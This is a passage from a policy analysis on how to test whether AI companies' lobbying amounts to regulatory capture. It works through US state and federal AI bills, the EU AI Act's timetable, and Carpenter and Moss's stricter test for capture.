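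Preemption is also only one of the ways the FRONTIER Act would affect a company. Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish a transparency report. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and an annual audit. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would have to give a licensed outside verifier continuing access to its records. Fines would reach $1 million per violation per day. A company in the top group would trade state rules for heavy federal ones, while a smaller rival would get the same relief from state rules with much lighter federal requirements, so two companies that both say they want "one national standard" may want very different bills.

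### What the executive order may have done in the states

The order's effects, if any, should show up in state legislatures. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC, a privacy group, said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. On a scorecard, this would count as a win for xAI.

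It is less clear whether the lawsuits caused that win. Polis had voiced doubts about the law when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it in 2025, so a rewrite was likely even without the lawsuits. The lawsuits may have affected how extensive the changes were.

On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican-sponsored bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. The letter probably contributed to its defeat, although most state bills die anyway. But it can't be used to measure AI companies' influence unless a researcher can find out whether any of them asked the White House to write it.

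### State bills that companies fought

The table shows the public positions of AI companies and their trade groups on four well-known bills.

| Bill | For | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Meta, Google | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Anthropic | Trade groups; OpenAI wanted other compliance routes | Governor signed it in September 2025 |
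| New York RAISE Act | Anthropic and OpenAI, for the final version | Leading the Future | Governor signed it in December 2025 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | None recorded | CCIA | Governor signed it in 2026 |

Opponents stopped one of the four bills, about as many as would be expected without any lobbying, because governors sign most bills that reach them. Gavin Newsom of California vetoes roughly one in six. If the other governors did the same, at least one of four bills would be vetoed about half the time. The sample also leaves out bills that companies stopped in committee, where lobbying may work best.

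SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and audits for the most expensive models, is one of the few cases where a company's influence on the text is fairly clear. Anthropic published a list of requested changes in July 2024. In August the sponsor accepted several of them, dropping a proposed state agency and the attorney general's power to seek penalties for poor safety practices before any harm occurred. The sponsor said publicly that the amendments responded to Anthropic, which is much better evidence of influence than a similarity between two documents.

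Then Newsom vetoed the bill, so Anthropic's wins on individual provisions brought it no direct benefit. OpenAI, Meta and Google got the result they wanted, but several prominent California Democrats in Congress had also opposed the bill. Newsom said he objected because it focused on the largest models whether or not they were used in risky settings. Any one of these objections could have been enough to cause the veto.

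The RAISE Act shows why provisions need separate scores. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated dropped the ban and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, but developers still had to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. A single score for the whole bill would record a loss for its opponents, while separate scores would record a win on the ban, a 90 percent cut in fines, and losses on safety plans and incident reporting.

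Much of the new text followed SB 53, so a text-matching program would identify California's legislature, not a company, as its source. Hochul may have conceded to lobbyists, or she may have wanted New York's rules to resemble California's, which would also help companies. Letters between her office and the companies could distinguish these explanations, and researchers can request them under the state's freedom of information law.

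Connecticut is the simplest case. The trade group CCIA testified against SB 5 in March 2026 and on May 7 asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it. He signed it, but a researcher would still have to compare drafts of the bill to see whether CCIA won any changes before the final vote.

Disagreements between companies complicate any count of what "the industry" won. In Illinois, Anthropic and OpenAI backed rival liability bills, so at least one AI company could have claimed a victory if either bill had passed. If two companies always take opposite sides, one of them wins every time, and the industry's success rate is 100 percent even if neither has any influence. Researchers should therefore track each company separately and pay most attention to cases where a company won something its rivals opposed.

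### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a longer series of drafts than any American law on AI, and it offers an early example of text that matches a company's request. In 2022 OpenAI argued to EU officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves, according to documents that *Time* magazine obtained and reported in June 2023. The text that the European Parliament approved that month did not class them as high-risk. But Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments, so OpenAI's influence on the text is uncertain. The result was also mixed for OpenAI, because Parliament added separate duties for the developers of such models, and the final law kept duties of this kind.

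The timetable is easier to score because it consists of dates. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the AI developer Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the European Commission to pause the law for two years. The Commission publicly refused within days, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2 as planned. But on November 19 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses.

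| Request for a two-year pause | Commission's proposal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, due August 2025 | No postponement | Lost |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, due August 2026 | Up to 16 months' delay, to December 2027 | Mixed |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, due August 2027 | Up to 12 months' delay, to August 2028 | Mixed |

The Commission proposed a pause two-thirds as long as the companies wanted for high-risk uses and half as long as they wanted for products. The table covers only that proposal, so the law that Parliament and member states adopt needs its own column.

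There were reasons for a delay besides lobbying. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and several governments wanted more time. The Commission was also cutting back other digital rules after Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. A delay caused only by late standards should have applied to the high-risk rules but not to those for general-purpose models, which did not depend on the same standards. The Commission proposed this kind of delay, so its proposal fits the standards explanation better than it fits the companies' request.

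The AI developers also disagreed about Europe's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Of the six, only Meta has clearly and publicly asked for a softer code. If the Commission later softens it, a researcher could credit Meta's lobbying only after checking whether the signatories had privately asked for the same change. The Commission's published list of meetings with lobbyists would show when each company had a chance to ask.

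## Testing for regulatory capture

If lobbying won a company the rule it wanted, the company had influence, but regulatory capture also requires that the lobbying made the rule worse for the public. An agency that drops a duplicate reporting form at a company's request has helped the company and may have helped everyone else. The rate of return on lobbying can't distinguish capture from harmless influence because it measures only the company's spending and gains.

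### Stigler's theory

The economist George Stigler gave capture theory its modern form in 1971, arguing that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Governments have powers that companies lack, such as forbidding a newcomer to open for business, so an industry with enough political influence will try to turn those powers against its rivals. Suppose a licensing rule costs 100 million consumers $2 each and earns five companies $30 million each. The public loses $200 million and the companies gain only $150 million, but a consumer has little reason to fight over $2, while each company could profitably spend millions to get the rule.

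Stigler also proposed a way to detect capture. He inferred a law's real purpose from who ended up better off, because its announced goals may have little to do with its effects. Carpenter and Moss reject this method in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They cite the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that every regulation moves income from somebody to somebody else, so a search for winners will always find some. For example, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI developers to work with outside verifiers, who would profit from it. By Stigler's reasoning, the verifiers could be the bill's real sponsors.

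Scholars have often relied on evidence just as weak, before and after Stigler. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new federal railway commission, arguing that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, but it contains only a prediction by one man with a stake in the outcome. A century later the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile companies had stopped asking for changes to the limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, and inferred that the limits now protected them from new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limits may have survived because federal rules are hard to change or because the public liked them.

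### A stricter test

Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. To claim it, a researcher has to do three things:

1. State the public interest in a form that somebody could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry meant to cause the move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

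Few cases pass the test for regulatory capture. The closest American case may be the Civil Aeronautics Board, which restricted entry into the airline business before Congress abolished it. A senior Justice Department lawyer told Congress in 1975 that such agencies generally used their discretion to favour the companies they regulated. Even in the Board's case, Carpenter and Moss doubt the evidence that the airlines' own actions caused the policy.

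The public interest is the hardest of the three requirements to meet because advocates can present almost any policy as serving it (Engstrom 2013). "AI should be safe" is useless as a standard because no policy clearly fails it. A better standard is that the government should have enough time to test a model that can find security holes in widely used software before its developer releases it. An opponent can attack that standard by showing that a delay leaves defenders without the tool while attackers use something similar.

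Carpenter and Moss don't say where the standard for the public interest should come from. Some people would use the repeated choices of democratic majorities, and others a calculation of costs and benefits. A commentary in ProMarket argues for checking agency decisions against a clear, widely accepted index of capture, but anyone who built one would face the same choice. A researcher can use the stated aims of a law such as the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53, but Congress has passed no general AI law.

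A formal model can also supply a standard for judging policy. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, weak safety rules for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no rules at all, while suitable rules for both can improve safety and performance. If the model is right, a lobbying campaign to move duties from developers to their business customers would push policy away from the public interest. The model is usable as a standard because critics can challenge its assumptions.

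The intent requirement is also hard to apply. Read strictly, the definition requires a company to know that it is pushing policy away from the public interest, so lobbying by an executive who sincerely believes that a lighter rule is better for everyone would not count as capture. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases, because they think false accusations are more common. Without internal documents, a researcher can usually show only that the company sought the change, and should describe the finding that way.

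Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a safety rule would bring the public $10 billion in net benefits if companies had no say. If lobbying reduces that to $6 billion, Carpenter and Moss call the capture weak, because the rule is still better than none. If lobbying turns it into a net loss of $1 billion, the capture is strong, and the public would be better off with no rule or a new one. This scale misses the loss when a company blocks a rule altogether, which matters for AI. The public is no worse off than it would be without regulation, but it loses the $10 billion the rule would have brought. Measuring this kind of capture requires estimating which rule would have passed without the company's influence.

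### Rules that burden rivals

People in AI policy make two opposite accusations of capture. One is that large developers promote safety rules in order to burden smaller rivals. The other is that companies use money and expertise to prevent rules. They imply different evidence:

| | Capture that blocks rivals | Capture that weakens rules |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | New duties that small companies struggle to meet | Duties shrink, arrive late or never arrive |
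| Who should support the change | Large companies | Most of the industry |
| Who should oppose it | Smaller rivals | Consumer and safety groups |
| Effect on rivals' share prices | They fall | They rise along with everyone's |

Accusations of regulatory capture can be a tactic. The LessWrong forum post *reverse regulatory capture* uses that term for companies complaining of capture in order to stop regulation. A researcher should therefore judge an accusation by the evidence for it and pay little attention to who makes it.

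Safety rules could protect large developers because fixed compliance costs take up a smaller share of their revenue. If an audit and its paperwork cost $10 million a year, that is about 0.015 percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but 2 percent for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. Large companies may also ask for laws that require what they already do, so that only their competitors have to change. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models, which is the kind of entry control Stigler described.

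Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that regulators know less about a new technology than the companies that build it, so they depend on those companies for advice, and the largest companies help write the rules meant to restrain them. In this account, procedure then makes the rules hard to update, which protects the early winners' position. Dickinson would instead rely on existing contract, fraud and injury law and let judges adapt it case by case.

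Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who questioned the attack on Alex Bores, proposes a different remedy in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He agrees that the most advanced AI needs oversight but argues against a central regulator, which he says would adapt too slowly and attract companies seeking favours. He also argues that AI capabilities get cheaper so quickly that a fixed threshold written for today's largest models will eventually cover companies too small to comply. Ball would instead have the government license several competing private bodies. Developers could choose to join one, and those that met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

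Ball's plan makes it harder to capture the whole system at once, but developers could choose the most lenient overseer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their bonds, which gave the agencies a reason to rate generously. Ball includes safeguards against overseers competing to be lenient, and whether the plan resists capture depends on whether the government is willing to use them.

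The accusation is strongest for open models, which anyone can download. Ball notes that their developers often can't monitor how people use a model or guarantee that its safeguards will stay in place. A law that required both would therefore ban their products but cost very little for a company that sells access through its own servers. It would burden a rival as large as Meta as well as start-ups.

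The record fits this accusation poorly, however. OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed California's SB 1047, which they would have had little reason to do if the bill favored large developers. Anthropic's conduct fits better, since it supported SB 53 and gave money to groups that want stronger rules. But SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act adds more at $5 billion, so start-ups escape most of the cost. Compliance at $10 million a year is also small compared with a $1 billion training run. The accusation would be more convincing if a large developer lobbied for lower revenue thresholds or for duties that developers of open models can't meet.

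### Money and expertise used to prevent rules

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the opposite accusation, that the AI industry can delay regulation by calling for more research, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did for years. AI companies also influence the evidence, because they decide what to disclose about their own systems and fund or employ many of the researchers who study them. One prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. Newsom also called for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047.

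Ties to industry don't make an argument wrong, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as an ally of the companies. They propose rules meant to produce evidence about AI's risks, such as incident reports. Support for these rules suggests a test, since a company that sincerely wants more evidence can be expected to back them, while one that wants delay can be expected to oppose them along with other rules. By this test, Anthropic and OpenAI look better than Leading the Future. Both companies came to support a final version of New York's RAISE Act that required incident reports, and Leading the Future opposed the act after they had done so.

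Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe a subtler route, in which companies use safety techniques as arguments against oversight. Some techniques help a company avoid an existing law. In 2021 Google told the European Commission that privacy methods that keep training data out of a developer's hands would make it hard to comply with the draft AI Act's rules on datasets. Other techniques help to change future law, as when companies present their safety tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments but too new to write into binding rules. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the immaturity of the science as a reason not to make SB 1047 too prescriptive.

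Yew and Judge identify how a safety claim could weaken a rule, which helps with the second step of the capture test but doesn't establish intent or cause. They don't claim that the techniques fail to protect people or that the companies act in bad faith. Google's results in Europe were mixed. The final law exempts open-source software, as Google asked, with exceptions for risky uses. Many researchers and non-profits also wanted this exemption, so it is poor evidence of Google's influence. The law has no explicit exemption for the privacy methods.

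The industry's conduct in 2024 makes the accusation of capture more plausible. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* contrasts the tech industry's fierce opposition to SB 1047, a fairly narrow bill, with the voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made with the government that August. Companies can end voluntary cooperation at will, so it constrains them less than a legal duty would. But the absence of a law is weak evidence of capture, because most bills fail and Congress passes little on any subject.

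### What policy experts see

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about which kind of capture the interviewees feared. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly American. None worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each of them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Two researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

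| Channel | What it means | Interviews that named it | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which problems and solutions get discussed | 15 | Almost none |
| Advocacy | Meetings, dinners, lobbying | 13 | Partial |
| Academic capture | Funding and hiring that shape research | 10 | Partial |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting facts | 9 | Almost none |
| Status | Deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 | None |
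| Media capture | Influence over news coverage | 7 | Partial |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations | 4 | Good for campaign money |

The last column is a rough judgement based on American disclosure rules. By that judgement, the channel that experts named most often leaves the least evidence, while campaign money, which has the best records, was among the channels they named least. A study based only on spending records could therefore miss most of the influence that worries these experts.

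Most interviewees worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One thought companies weren't seeking barriers to entry because they had not yet made money from AI, but that reason no longer applies. Another said that such barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, which is still true.

The interviews record what experts believed, so they can't show how well any channel works. The list may have prompted answers that interviewees would not have volunteered. The sample was small and not random, and the researchers looked only for harmful influence. The interviews took place more than a year before Leading the Future launched, so donations would probably rank higher today.

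Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) see the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law and accuse governments of complicity. Both could be right, since the studies are two years apart, but they may also rest on different views of what policy should be. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in fifteen interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

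### A checklist

The methods in the earlier sections each supply part of the proof.

| Step | Methods that supply evidence | What would count against capture |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State a public interest that others can dispute | Aims of the law, an agency's published criteria, cost-benefit studies | The policy meets the standard |
| 2. Show that policy moved away from it, towards the industry | Scorecards that compare drafts, approval rates among similar applicants, event studies of what the change was worth | The change also helps the public, or companies gain nothing |
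| 3. Show that the industry sought the move | Dated letters, lobbying reports, meeting records | Companies asked for something else, or for opposite things |
| 4. Show that its action caused the move | Close elections, donors compared with non-donors, changes before and after a shock | The same change happened where companies did nothing |
| 5. Rule out other explanations | The four tests below | Another explanation fits at least as well |

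Researchers should write down the standard for step 1 before they look at who won, or they will be tempted to define the public interest as whatever the industry opposed. They should also avoid treating several partly proven steps as proof of capture. If each of the first four steps has a 70 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 24 percent. The study of tariff exemptions comes unusually close to proving every step, because the agency published its criteria and donors' results differed from those of similar applicants, but it does not show that the public was worse off.

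Even if the first four steps hold, a link between what an industry wants and what it gets can have innocent explanations. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) lists ordinary representation, sensible attention to differences between companies, and cases in which the industry and the public want the same thing. Four such explanations need particular care in AI policy.

Shared ideology is the most obvious alternative to capture. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a belief, common among policymakers since 2022, that removing safety rules will help their country win an AI race and so make it more secure. Officials who believe this would oppose the rules without any lobbying. Their earlier speeches and votes can show whether they believed it before they met the companies. A better test is to look at decisions where the belief conflicts with the companies'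 interests. An official who wants to beat China should oppose selling it advanced chips, so one who supports both deregulation and chip sales is following the industry more closely than the belief.

Honest persuasion is hard to distinguish from regulatory capture because lobbyists do supply useful facts. A company may convince an agency that a test is impossible to run, and the agency may be right to drop it. The researcher can check whether the company's claim was accurate, whether the company withheld contrary facts, and whether independent experts with the same information would have made the same decision. If all three answers favour the company, the rule change is evidence of honest lobbying and a sound decision by the agency.

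A third possibility is that officials did what voters wanted. Polls from before and after the change can show this, especially where opinion varies between states. If a state weakens its AI law when public support for the law falls, lobbying may have had no effect. Polls are conclusive only if the public knew about the provision, and few voters have an opinion on details such as the length of a testing period.

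Finally, officials may be the ones applying pressure. In 1987 the legal scholar Fred McChesney described rent extraction, in which politicians threaten a costly rule so that companies will pay them to drop it. The tactic works best against companies with expensive assets they can't move, such as data centres. Suppose a legislator threatens a rule that would cost a company $100 million, the company gives $5 million to the legislator's allies, and the legislator drops it. The return is 1,900 percent by the formula in the earlier section, but the company is $5 million worse off than if nobody had made the threat.

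Detecting rent extraction requires knowing whether politicians or companies acted first. The signs are bills that return every session without advancing, threats that cluster before fundraising deadlines, and companies that start giving only after a threat. The government's share of Nvidia's chip sales to China, first 15 percent and then 25 percent, looks somewhat similar, but that money went to the government, while McChesney's theory concerns payments that benefit politicians.

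### The order Trump called off in May 2026

Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks spoke to Trump shortly before he cancelled the signing of his order on AI testing. The version he signed 12 days later cut the testing period from 90 days to 30.

| Step | Mark | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest | Suggested | The government wanted time to test powerful models, but nobody has published how long it needs |
| Move towards the industry | Shown | The testing period fell by 60 days, and some in the industry had wanted even less |
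| Move away from the public interest | Missing | No evidence that 30 days is too short |
| Industry sought it | Suggested | The calls took place, but what the callers asked for comes from unnamed sources |
| Industry caused it | Suggested | The timing fits, but accounts of Trump's reasons conflict |
| Other explanations | Missing | Ideology and honest persuasion both fit |

The administration's change of mind provides the best available standard. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that officials who had dismissed safety concerns a year earlier now wanted reviews by the Commerce Department's AI centre, and that the National Security Agency was using a new model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. A researcher could therefore ask the agencies' testers how long they need. If they say 20 days, the shorter period saved developers time without harming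 the public.

This change is also hard to explain by ideology alone, because Trump reportedly dislikes regulation, yet he had been ready to sign the longer version and did sign the shorter one. The callers may have honestly persuaded him that a 90-day wait would help China, which would explain the change just as well. Sacks's PAC gave $1 million to a pro-Trump super PAC on the day of the signing, which could be a reward, a response to pressure or a coincidence.

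Even if every mark improved, a single order would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires a repeated shift. The industry was also divided, since OpenAI and Anthropic had favoured voluntary testing. The most useful missing evidence is a dated series of drafts. If a draft from before the calls already said 30 days, the calls did not cause the cut.

### Preemption

Preemption of state AI rules is a better test because companies have repeatedly and publicly sought it. A reasonable standard is that Congress should override state rules only where federal rules protect people at least as well at lower cost. Supporters of preemption can dispute this standard by showing that the state rules cost more than the harm they prevent.

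| Step | Mark | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest | Suggested | The standard can be tested, but nobody has measured the protection that state laws provide |
| Move towards the industry | Suggested | The December 2025 order threatens states, but no federal law overrides their AI rules as a whole |
| Move away from the public interest | Suggested | The order threatens state rules without putting federal protections in their place |
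| Industry sought it | Shown | OpenAI asked for it in March 2025, and trade groups campaigned for it |
| Industry caused it | Missing | No study compares similar officials with and without industry ties |
| Other explanations | Missing | The administration opposed most AI regulation anyway |

The ten-year freeze that the House passed in 2025 failed the standard because it would have stopped states from regulating without putting federal rules in their place. The Senate removed it, so it was at most an attempt at capture. That autumn, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*, Republicans tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill while the White House drafted its executive order. Senator Brian Schatz promised that Democrats would block the bill if it included preemption. Trump signed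 the order in December, which gave companies part of what they wanted without a vote in Congress.

That persistence is consistent with capture, whose definition includes repeated effort, but a president who opposes AI regulation could also explain it. David Sacks's ties to both the White House and AI investors make these explanations harder to separate. Public opinion is a weaker explanation, since lawmakers from both parties rejected the freeze and hundreds of state legislators opposed the June 2026 draft.

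Conservatives' usual support for states' authority can be used to test the ideological explanation. A researcher could list the Republicans in Congress who have voted to protect that authority on other subjects, then see which of them sponsored or publicly backed preemption for AI. If AI donors had given much more to those who backed preemption than to the rest, after accounting for party leadership and committee seats, ideology would be a weaker explanation for their support. The 99 to 1 vote can't separate the two groups because almost everyone voted the same way, so the researcher would have to use sponsorships, amendments and public letters. Gifts made before a member took a position would be stronger evidence than later ones, which may be rewards for taking it.

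The FRONTIER Act could change the marks in either direction. If it passes in the form its sponsor described in November 2026, stricter state laws would survive alongside new federal duties, and policy would have moved towards the standard. If Congress restores the June draft's broad preemption and drops the audits, that would show step 2, and the researcher could compare companies' earlier positions with the provisions that changed.
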